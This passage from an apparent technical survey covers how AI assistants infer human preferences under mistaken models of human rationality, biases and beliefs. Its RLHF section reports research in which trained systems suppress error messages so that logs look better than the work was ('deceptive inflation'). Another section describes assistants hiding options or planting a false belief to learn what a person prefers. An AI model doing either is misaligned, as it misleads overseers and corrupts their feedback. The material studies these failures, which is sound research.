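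Freedman and colleagues sort these mistakes by whether the assistant's model left out real options, added options that the person did not have, or did both, and by whether the best option was available to the person. They ignore cases in which the person picks an option missing from the model, since that choice would reveal the mistake. They simulated people giving demonstrations on four small maps containing lava, with 24 cases for each kind of mistake. The losses below are relative to an assistant with the correct set of options, so a negative number means that the mistake helped.

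| The assistant's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Added options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Did both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Added options | No | 0.23 |
| Did both | No | 2.06 |

The first three averages are too close to zero to mean much. For the top two rows, this also follows from a theorem. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected loss is exactly zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

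The median loss was also zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large losses, and the worst, 24.7, accounts for half of it. The assistant infers the reverse of the person's preferences when her choice is the worst of the options it thinks she had. In one of the paper's examples, she had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the assistant considered was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that she wanted to walk a long way through lava.

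Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options. This helps in the peanut example: if the assistant thinks she saw all three bags, the probability of "prefers cheap" stays at 0.5, because she passed over both a cheaper bag and a more expensive one. But it doesn't protect someone who missed the best option and saw nothing worse than what she chose. The shopper who notices only the flashy bag is in that position, and the robot errs by assuming she had more options than she noticed.

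The same problem came up in a separate test with a more realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the assistant assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava. The loss was 0.67. People often overlook good options, so assuming a large set of options is safer than assuming a small one, but it is still a bad guess. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot could check with the person which options she had, and this seems more promising.

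### Biases mistaken for noise

The simulations in *Human irrationality* compare errors across a wider range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control. The main test used 20 random decision problems with 64 candidate reward functions each. When the assistant mistook a systematic bias for Boltzmann noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

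Knowing the type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the assistant was wrong about how strong the bias was. For short-sightedness, the assistant could even be slightly wrong about the type. Some simulated people looked a fixed number of steps ahead, and others discounted the future heavily. An assistant that confused the two still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. For example, the short-sighted person in the gridworld didn't see the top reward. An assistant that wrongly thinks she discounts heavily still expects her to neglect distant rewards, so it has less reason to conclude that she doesn't value the top one.

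This is consistent with the theorem that no error in the discount factor is tolerable, because the reward function in these random problems had only three unknown numbers, each with four possible values, which leaves almost no room for potential shaping. The simulations therefore fit the view that discount errors are most dangerous when the reward function is flexible. Each simulated person also had only one bias, whereas real people have several at once, which may make it harder for an assistant to identify the right type.

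The errors compare as follows.

| Error in the human model | Effect on the inferred preferences | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong β | None on the ranking of policies | The person is Boltzmann-rational with a single β, and the environment stays the same |
| Wrong pattern of random mistakes | The best policy is still right, but the ranking of the others may be wrong | The assistant assumes Boltzmann rationality, and the person takes the best action most often in every state |
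| Mistakes by someone the assistant thinks is perfectly optimal | No guarantee | Applies to any kind of mistake |
| Slightly wrong discount factor or transition function | Can reverse preferences | The reward function is unrestricted |
| The same error with few unknowns | Roughly proportional to the error | Behaviour responds clearly to each unknown, and the true reward function is among the candidates |
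| Wrong set of options | Often none, but can reverse preferences | Reversal occurs when the person's choice is the worst of the assumed options |
| Systematic bias mistaken for noise | Can be worse than learning nothing | Knowing the type of bias often helps, even if its strength is wrong |

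## Can an assistant learn a person's biases instead of assuming them?

An assistant can learn a person's biases from data, but only if someone first tells it something about what she wants or what counts as a bias. It cannot learn this from her behaviour alone, however much it observes.

### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call a human model a planner. Like Skalse and Abate, they treat it as a function from reward functions to policies, but here the assistant has to infer this function too. Its only evidence is the person's policy π, and a planner p and a reward function R fit that evidence if

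p(R) = π

Suppose a traveller chooses between a quiet room and a cheap one, and always books the quiet one. Three very different pairs fit.

| Planner | Value of quiet | Value of cheap | What the assistant should book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Quiet |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Cheap |
| Picks quiet whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |

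The planner in the last row ignores rewards, so it would fit the behaviour just as well with any other reward function. This proves that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Watching the person in other environments does not help. It can resolve some ambiguities about a person who acts optimally, but someone who maximizes her rewards behaves, in every environment, exactly like someone who minimizes the negative of those rewards.

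The assistant cannot guarantee a small loss by being cautious either. If each room's value can be anything from −1 to 1, the most she can lose on a booking is 2. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1, and no other rule has a lower limit. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the more general result that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

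### Why simplicity may not choose the right one

A traveller who always picks what she likes least seems far-fetched, so a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it.

By this measure, reversing both the planner and the rewards adds almost no complexity, because it takes only two minus signs. If the minus signs added ten bits, a prior that halves a pair's probability for every extra bit would still favour the shorter program by about a thousand to one. But which program is shorter can depend on the programming language, and no fact about the traveller determines which language to use.

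Empty explanations are also very short. Any program that prints a pair that fits her behaviour needs only a small addition to print the behaviour itself, and another to print the explanation that she wants nothing and simply acts this way. No explanation that fits can therefore be much shorter than this one. The same is true of the explanation that she gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and so never makes a mistake.

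The last step of the argument is that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it would have to specify how far each of her choices departs from her interests. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they will pay for goods, so a reasonable explanation would have to include the strength of that effect for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. If behaviour really does come from something like wants and plans, a reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that works. Physicists, too, look for simple theories even though anyone can write down "laws" that merely list everything that happens. The point about the minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture.

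### How far a few assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about the planner or the rewards, which observation cannot provide, but not that it is hopeless. One such assumption may be enough. Skalse and Abate proved that if a person takes her best action more often than any other in every situation, a Boltzmann assistant will learn what is best for her. For the traveller, that assumption rules out every row of the table except the top one.

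It isn't true of everyone, though. Suppose the website puts a "most popular" badge on one of the two rooms at random. When the quiet room has the badge, the traveller books it 95 per cent of the time. When the cheap room has it, she books the cheap room 85 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann model with β = 1 fits this if quiet is worth 0.6 to her and the badge 2.3. The assistant has learned how the badge affects her choices, but not whether the effect is a bias. The assistant should book the quiet room if the badge merely sways her, but whichever room has the badge if she enjoys staying where other people stay.

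A designer could settle this case by telling the assistant that badges are a bias. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, gives an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many such labels the assistant would need. On the optimistic view, a few labelled examples give it a rough idea of what a preference is, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers, encyclopedias and fiction. On the pessimistic view, biases and preferences are too mixed up for this to work. The assistant treats a psychology paper as more human behaviour to predict, and it makes large mistakes where it has no labels. Armstrong's example of a hard case is anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay, which is formally very close to a taste.

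Language models trained on human writing can explain what anchoring is and why it counts as a bias, which is some evidence that an assistant could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. But the models learned these judgements from people, who often disagree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational.

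Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call is consistent with both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner, provided we knew what its variables stood for. With a human Alice, we would have to work this out from her brain.

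### Learning biases from demonstrations

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could use examples of a person's behavior to learn how she plans. They assumed that she plans in the same way in similar environments, so that her behavior across many tasks can reveal one set of biases. The same behavior would also fit a person who has the opposite goals and plans to defeat them, so they also assumed either that the assistant knows what she wanted in some of the tasks or that her planning is close to optimal.

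The tasks were random 14-by-14 gridworlds with rewards on seven squares. There were 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. One was optimal, and five had a bias: short-sightedness, overconfidence or underconfidence about where a move would lead, or one of two forms of inconsistency over time. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. When the rewards were known for 7,000 of them, the network learned the planner from those and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. Without known rewards, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The score is the share of the available reward that an optimal planner would collect if it planned with the inferred rewards.

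| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume that the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% |
| The same, without the near-optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row nearly demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without a normative assumption, the network predicted the demonstrators' actions best but learned almost nothing about what they wanted.

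Both ways of learning the biases beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues were not very encouraged, because they found that the neural network's approximate planning lowered scores more than learning the biases raised them. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent, against 86.9 per cent for the network trained on known rewards. The exact planner also did better for all five demonstrators who had a bias but made no random mistakes, even though it had no model of their biases. However, it scored under 9 per cent for two of the demonstrators who did make random mistakes, and averaged only 71.9 per cent over all twelve. Their pessimism therefore seems right for demonstrators who are consistently biased, but too strong for those who also make random mistakes. An exact planner that allows for random mistakes would be a fairer comparison.

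The simulations were also designed to satisfy the assumptions. Each simulated demonstrator had the same bias in every task, whereas a real person may be short-sighted about money but not about health. To use the method with a real person, someone also has to know what that person wanted in the tasks with known rewards.

### People who are still learning

Some mistakes are temporary because the person is still learning what she likes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a no-regret learner, whose average regret shrinks to zero, and a Boltzmann learner, who applies the Boltzmann formula to her current estimates of the rewards. Those estimates approach the true values.

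If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who copies the no-regret learner's latest choice loses at most 1 more in total than she does. If she has lost 100 after 10,000 choices, the observer has lost at most 101. But the observer may not learn her other preferences. Someone who always books the quiet room has no regret whether the cheap room is worthless to her or she likes it just as much, so the observer will never find out which is true.

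A Boltzmann learner tries everything now and then, so the frequencies of her choices reveal how much she values each option. Suppose β is 2 and she books the quiet room 60 per cent of the time, the cheap one 30 per cent and the one with a sea view 10 per cent. Quiet is then worth ln(60/30)/2 ≈ 0.35 more to her than cheap, and cheap is worth ln(30/10)/2 ≈ 0.55 more than the sea view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, once she has tried every option, the error of such an estimate after n choices is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

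(2/κβ) × √(2 ln(2kn/ε)/n) + f(n)/(κn)

Here k is the number of options, κ is the probability of the option she picks least often, and f(n) is an upper bound on the total error in her own estimates so far. The first term comes from the assistant having seen a limited number of choices, and the second from her own learning.

Both terms shrink slowly. With the three rooms, ε = 0.05 and f(n) = √n, the bound is about 0.63 after 10,000 bookings, which is more than the difference between quiet and cheap. After a million bookings it is about 0.07. Real errors may be much smaller, since the bound covers the worst case. The guarantee also requires the observer to know β.

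Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether an observer can be sure of learning a Boltzmann learner's best action. But in the single-state case, the bound above gives a guarantee. If no estimated reward is off by more than 0.07, the option that looks best is at most 0.14 worse than the best option. Their conjecture of a better bound that does not depend on how rarely the learner picks her least favourite option remains open.

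Neither model covers someone whose bias prevents her from learning. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, simulated people with confirmation bias, who tend to mistake a bad result for a good one when they already expect the option to be good. Such a person can stay with a poor option forever. After 1,000 rounds, the biased people had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones, and an assistant that copied their latest choice would have lost about as much as the biased people.

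An observer who sees only a person's choices also cannot detect some biases. Suppose two restaurants are good on 40 and 60 per cent of visits, and a diner remembers half of her bad meals as good. She then thinks they are good on 70 and 80 per cent of visits, and chooses exactly as an unbiased diner would if those were the true figures. In simulations with a bias of this kind, classifiers given up to 800 choices did no better than chance at telling the biased diner from the unbiased one. Missing this bias does little damage, since she still prefers the better restaurant. An observer who also saw how good the meals were could detect it.

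Biechy and colleagues prove that an experiment can reveal confirmation bias if the assistant makes the person's favourite option fail repeatedly. A biased person keeps choosing that option after an unbiased person would have given up on it. In their simulations, 16 failures in a row were enough to separate the two groups well. They consider the experiment far too disruptive to use on real people, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited.

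### What if there is no single true reward function?

All of these methods assume that the person has one true reward function. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this assumption is a normative commitment, and a false one. Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality often have no common measure. If so, no weighting of them is correct, however much data the assistant collects. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) likewise argues that preference data cannot reveal a person's values where she has no preference.

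This matters in practice because it affects the estimates. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person who must choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose differently on different occasions.

For example, a woman cannot rank an evening with her family against an evening of volunteering, so when forced to choose, she picks each half the time. Adding a good dinner to the family evening does not change this. But she prefers the family evening with dinner to the one without, and picks it 88 per cent of the time. No reward function fits all three facts, because if volunteering is worth as much as the family evening both with and without dinner, then dinner is worth nothing. With β = 2 and equally many choices of each kind, the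 best-fitting Boltzmann model values the dinner at 0.54, when her choices about dinner alone imply 1, because the model must also fit her choices between options she cannot rank.

One reply is to replace the single reward function with a set. Benavoli and colleagues let the assistant work with several utility functions and compare options by dominance. Roughly, one option beats another only if it is at least as good by every function and better by some. Bounds on regret still apply if they hold for every function in the set. Suppose a family evening scores 1 for family and 0 for community, volunteering scores the reverse, and a street party with the family scores 0.6 for both. If any weight on family between 0.3 and 0.7 is acceptable, with the rest on community, the street party has a regret of at most 0.1, while the family evening could have a regret of 0.4.

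Spizzirri answers that this only postpones the problem, because the assistant must still choose one action, and that always requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. This is a fair point about how to choose, but the limit of 0.1 holds however the assistant chose the street party. The limit depends on the set and on how we scale the scores, and somebody has to decide both.

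### What counts as an error

Estimation error is a distance from the truth, so its meaning depends on what we take the truth to be. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, the error is always relative to a normative assumption. Two designers who disagree about whether the badge is a bias will disagree about how wrong the same estimate is, and no number of further bookings will settle the disagreement. For someone who is still learning what she prefers, the truth is what her own estimates are approaching, so an assistant can be wrong about her current opinion but right about her preferences.

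When a set of acceptable preferences describes a person, an estimate can rank two options that she does not rank. This is an error even if the ranking agrees with some function in the set. The set itself can also be wrong. If it includes preferences she would reject, the bound still holds but is weaker than necessary. If it leaves out one she would accept, the bound may fail when judged by that preference.

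## Why does it matter what the person actually believes?

The same choice can support opposite conclusions about what a person wants, depending on what she believes. Suppose a hotel has two rooms left, a quiet one and a cheap one, and the traveller books the quiet one. If she knows which is which, she probably wants quiet. With β = 2 and a prior of 0.3, the probability that she wants quiet rises to 0.76, as before. But if she has mixed up the two rooms, she thinks she is booking the cheap one, and the probability falls to 0.05. If the assistant thinks a mix-up is as likely as not, the booking should leave its estimate at 0.3.

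The belief model is the part of the human model that represents what the person thinks is true, given what she has seen. Many human models leave it out and treat her as if she knows the facts.

### What a person can be wrong about

A person can have false beliefs about the state of the world, such as which room is quiet. She can also be wrong about how the world works, like the person who thought the floor was slippery. Hong and colleagues' bound for false beliefs about the effects of one's actions applies to this second kind of error. Finally, she can be wrong about what an AI system did for her. If she praises a system for finishing a job that it only seemed to finish, her praise shows that she wants the job done, but an assistant that ignores her beliefs will infer that she likes jobs that look finished.

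Early methods dealt with the first two. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) infers a person's beliefs and preferences together. If someone walks past a café, the method can consider that she dislikes it or that she thinks it is closed. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) estimates what a person thinks her actions do. It uses her behaviour in tasks where her goal is already known, so that her mistakes reveal how she thinks the controls work. As with learning biases, someone first has to tell the assistant what she wanted in some of the tasks.

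### Learning from someone who sees only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people's beliefs about what an AI system did. The setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of the system's behaviors, an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, and the system is trained further to earn more of that reward.

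In their model, the system's work is a sequence of states s with a return G(s), the discounted sum of its rewards. The person sees only an observation o, such as a log file, and works out what probably happened. The belief matrix B records her conclusions. It has a row for every observation and a column for every sequence, and the entry B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing o. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the return she expects after each observation:

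(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s)

The sum runs over all sequences. She then chooses between observations by the Boltzmann formula, using these expected returns instead of the rewards. The true returns affect her choices only through B·G, so her feedback contains no other information about them.

Standard RLHF assumes that the person giving feedback saw everything. If a given sequence always produces the same observation, RLHF therefore assigns it the return she *thinks* it had, and training favours whatever looks best to her on average.

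### Looking good at the expense of being good

Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) the average return the person thinks it has. E⁺(π) is the average amount by which she overestimates the work, counting zero when she doesn't, and E⁻(π) is the average amount by which she underestimates it. Then

J_obs(π) = J(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the best one. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the reference and makes the person overestimate more. In overjustification, the policy is worse than the reference but makes her underestimate less. For example, a student might spend a whole meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

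They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The proof needs only the equation above. Compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This requires a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification.

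Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. A system that happens to produce misleading work gets better feedback, and training then makes such work more common. The problem would disappear if the person knew the system's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, because her overestimates and underestimates would cancel out on average, but someone reading a log file is unlikely to meet both conditions.

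### The software-installation experiments

In the first of Lang and colleagues' two examples, a system installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The person sees only the log. The driver is worth 1, CUDA is worth another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5. The system can suppress error messages so that a failed attempt does not appear in the log, but a hidden failure is worth −6.

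Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the person thinks it equally likely that the system hid a failure and that it never tried to install CUDA. The average returns are then:

| What the system does after installing the driver | True return | Return as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
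| Tries CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the system to suppress errors, and she overestimates its work by 1.5 on average. Greater suspicion would prevent this deceptive inflation here, because suppressing errors is no longer advantageous once she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6.

Suspicion can also do damage. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, so the system should stop after the driver, but the person is 90 per cent sure that a short log hides a failure. She then values stopping at −4.4 and an attempt with normal logging at −2.5, which is the attempt's true value. RLHF therefore teaches the system overjustification, which here means showing her that it hid nothing by making an attempt that will probably fail.

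In the second example, the system installs the programming language Python and then tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The normal log records failures but not successes. A verbose log records both, but the person would rather not read it, so it carries a penalty of 1. If the normal log has no entry for NumPy, she has to guess whether the system installed it or didn't try.

In both examples, Lang and colleagues trained systems on a simulated person's choices. They compared standard RLHF with a version that was given her exact belief matrix.

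| Task and chance of success | Her belief when the log is silent | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the correct belief matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hid a failure | Suppresses errors (deceptive inflation) | Suppresses errors (deceptive inflation) |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hid a failure | Tries with normal logging (overjustification) | Stops, which is best |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that it installed NumPy | Stops without trying (both failures) | Tries with normal logging, which is best |
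| NumPy, 50% | 10% that it installed NumPy | Uses the verbose log (overjustification) | Tries with normal logging, which is best |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, though Lang and colleagues chose those cases to show its failures. They also varied the person's beliefs and the penalties for hidden failures and verbose logs. In the CUDA task, the system's behaviour changed where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four cases. These are very small simulated problems, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real training goes wrong in this way.

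### What remains unknown when the beliefs are known

Knowing the person's beliefs exactly did not help in the first row of the table. Lang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about identifiability. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence. A return function G̃ fits all of her feedback exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c adds the same amount to every sequence, so it never changes the best policy. The kernel of B, ker B, contains the changes to the returns that average to zero in every row, so she would not notice them whatever she saw. The image of Γ, im Γ, contains the return functions that some reward function could produce. Lang and colleagues call the intersection of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, unlimited feedback identifies the return function up to the constant c.

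In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. Suppose the person sees that log and thinks both cases are equally likely. We can then add 10 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 10 from the reward for success with normal logging. Her feedback stays the same, but suppressing errors now seems to be by far the best policy. This is worse than the potential shaping discussed earlier, which does not change the best policy as long as the discount factor is right.

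The theory also predicts an ambiguity in the second row of the table, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result there to luck.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity, even though a silent log can mean two different things. The person can see when the system stops at once, when it fails at once, and when it fails after installing Python. These three returns determine the return for stopping after installing Python, which equals the return for failing after installing Python, minus the return for failing at once, plus the return for stopping at once. Her reaction to the silent log then reveals the value of a successful installation.

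Modeling the person's beliefs correctly can lead to a worse choice. Suppose options a, b and c have rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and she cannot tell a from b. Standard RLHF learns the correct rewards, since a and b both look worth 0 to her. With the correct belief matrix, a learner can infer from her feedback only that a and b average 0 under her beliefs. If she thinks them equally likely, rewards of 5, −5 and 1 also fit her feedback, and a learner that adopted those rewards would choose a. A learner with the correct belief matrix therefore also needs a cautious way to choose among the return functions that fit.

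### How exact must the belief model be?

No assistant will know B exactly. Suppose it uses B + Δ instead, where the error Δ has size at most ρ. The size of a matrix here is its operator norm, the most by which it can stretch a vector of length 1. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero and ρ is small enough, the estimated returns satisfy

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

The factor Q depends on how well conditioned B is, meaning how much of the difference between returns remains in what the person expects. Q is large when very different returns would lead to nearly the same feedback. How small ρ has to be also depends on how well conditioned B is.

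The theorem also bounds regret. It limits the error in every policy's average return, so the assistant can overrate the policy it picks by at most that limit and underrate the best policy by at most the same amount. The regret is therefore at most twice the limit.

For example, suppose a robot packs each box either carelessly, worth −1, or carefully, worth 2. The person sees a blurry photo of each box. She assigns probability p to the kind of packing the photo seems to show and 1 − p to the other, so the rows of B are (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p).

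With p = 2/3, she expects a return of 0 from a box that looks careless and 1 from a box that looks careful. An assistant that knows p can recover the true rewards, −1 and 2, from these expectations. If each entry of its matrix is off by 0.02, so that it assumes p ≈ 0.687, it infers rewards of about −0.84 and 1.84. The error is small, and the assistant still packs carefully.

With p = 0.51, she hardly trusts the photos and expects returns of 0.47 and 0.53. The difference between these returns is only a fiftieth of the difference between the rewards, so the assistant has to multiply it by 50. If its matrix is again off by 0.02 in each entry and it assumes p = 0.49, it thinks she treats each photo as weak evidence for the opposite of what it shows. It then infers rewards of 2 and −1, and the robot packs carelessly.

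Lang and colleagues give a general limit on ρ and a looser one for square, invertible matrices like this one.

| | p = 2/3 | p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error (ρ) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Limit for square matrices | 0.167 | 0.01 |
| General limit | 0.027 | 0.0001 |
| Inferred rewards (true: −1 and 2) | −0.84 and 1.84 | 2 and −1 |

Only the theorem's version for square matrices covers the first case, and no version covers the reversal. At p = 0.51, each entry would have to be within 0.005 of its true value.

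Even when the condition is met, the bound can be too loose to be useful. At p = 2/3, the bound for square matrices allows an error of 1.61 in the estimated returns, about seven times the actual error of 0.23. The resulting limit on regret is 3.2, but the most the robot can lose is 3, by packing carelessly. The limit falls below 3, and so rules out the wrong choice, only once each entry is within about 0.018. The general version of the bound is much looser, with a Q of 981, compared with 18 for the square version.

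The theorem shows that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in the beliefs does only limited damage. But whether an error is small enough depends on the person's true beliefs, which the assistant is unsure about. In the photo example, someone who trusts what she sees gives feedback that is much easier to interpret, so a sharper photo may help more than a better model of how she reads blurry ones.

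### Using a richer model instead of an exact one

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that a person thinks in features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security hole. People don't think by assigning a probability to every possible sequence of events, and writing down all those probabilities would be impractical for any real task. Each feature has a reward. The code's true return is the sum of these rewards, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The person's feedback adds up the same rewards but weights them by how strongly she *believes* each feature is present.

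Suppose a person reviews several pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. If she sees no holes in the others either, her feedback contains no information about whether she minds security holes. A reward function that favours security holes would fit her feedback perfectly.

She might also rate a second piece of code, which differs only in that she notices the hole. If she rates the first at 1 and the second at −4, a hole must be worth −5 to her. An assistant that knows she missed the hole in the first piece can work out that its true return is also −4. Her mistake does no damage, because the assistant knows about it and has seen her react to the hole in the second piece. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity is zero if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the examples. They call such a belief model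 complete.

The assistant still has to know which features the person uses and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with the idea of covering. One belief model covers another if, for every reward function in the second, the first has a reward function that gives the same true returns and the same feedback. The two models can use entirely different features. If a model is complete and covers the person's true belief model, then any of its reward functions that fits her feedback gives the correct returns.

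A richer model covers more possible people, but its ambiguity is at least as large as that of the model it covers. Lang and Forré illustrate this problem with a simulated hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The person sees the grid from below and cares where the hand and button are relative to each other, but not whether the scene is mirrored or rotated. A model that distinguishes all sixteen arrangements covers hers. If it also requires mirrored and rotated scenes to have the same reward, it has no ambiguity. Without that requirement, the reward could be 1 higher for pressing in one arrangement and 1 lower for pressing in its mirror image without changing her feedback, because the two arrangements look the same from below.

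Covering therefore replaces exact knowledge with three weaker but still demanding assumptions. The model must be able to represent everything the person cares about, including her mistakes. It must have no ambiguity. Her feedback must also be a sum of the features, weighted by the same rewards that determine the true return.

The first assumption is hard to check. If the assistant misses the same security hole as the person, its model can fit all of her feedback and still be wrong about what the code is worth, because covering also depends on the true returns, which nobody observes. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that only nearly covers hers.

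Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models. Researchers have found that linear maps can translate some of these representations into concepts people understand. A linear translation from the model's features to the person's is enough for covering if it correctly captures both what is true and what she believes. This approach is reasonable to explore, but it is still only a proposal, and it requires an AI model that represents what the person misses.

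### When a good assistant hides things

An assistant can also change what the person believes by controlling what she sees. In the examples of deceptive inflation, training rewarded the system for looking good. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that does pursue the person's payoff would ever hide information from her. They study assistance games in which both players may see only part of the world, a class that includes the partially observable off-switch game. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects on the world and the same reward but given her more information.

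The best assistant often reveals its failures. In one example, an assistant's attempt to install software succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the software is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she should not run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant turns logging on. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant that sees only what the person sees never needs to interfere with her observations, as long as she responds optimally.

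An assistant may have to hide information from a person if it knows something she doesn't. Suppose she asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can only tell her by removing versions from the list. If two of the six available versions will work, a random pick from the full list succeeds a third of the time, while any pick from a list of just those two succeeds. So every optimal solution involves hiding some versions.

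This only seems to contradict the classic theorem that extra information never makes a single decision-maker worse off. If she knows how the assistant filters the list, she can learn from a short list which versions work, which she couldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal solution never involves interference if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. They also show that a person who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated. Interference then leaves her less certain but not misled, which is why they don't call it deception. If the assistant can message her freely, it doesn't need to filter the list.

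The filter helps only if the assistant is right about which versions are compatible. If it wrongly removes the one version that works, she cannot pick it and may never learn that it was available.

Emmons and colleagues found that the assistant may also interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose she chooses between two computers for a job, both built around ordinary processors, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between an ordinary machine and one with graphics chips. If it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. This works only because she believes what she sees, so here the assistant does give her a false belief. It would not need to if she could tell it what she prefers.

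A person's own mistakes can also give the assistant a reason to hide information from her. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can give her a long manual, from which she learns which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she learns only which is better. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The summary helps because she is less likely to choose wrongly when she expects the better setting to be worth 4 than when she knows it is worth 1. The gain is small and depends entirely on the human model. Someone who always takes the better setting would do equally well with the manual or the summary, and would be worse off with the summary if she needed to know the stakes for some other decision.

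In simulations of a person choosing among five products, the assistant and the person each knew facts about the products that the other didn't, and the assistant could communicate only by hiding products. When she chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four, which amounts to choosing for her. As her choices became more reliable, hiding four did more harm, because it kept her from using what she knew. An assistant that wrongly thinks a competent person chooses at random would therefore take the decision away from her, and the only choices it saw would be ones it had already made for her.

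## What changes when the person and the assistant adapt to each other?

A person who knows that an assistant is learning from her can choose her actions to teach it, and the two can then do better than if the assistant only watched her act as usual. But the assistant has to be right about how she teaches. If it mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching, she can end up worse off than with an assistant that treats all her behaviour as ordinary.

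### Acting and teaching

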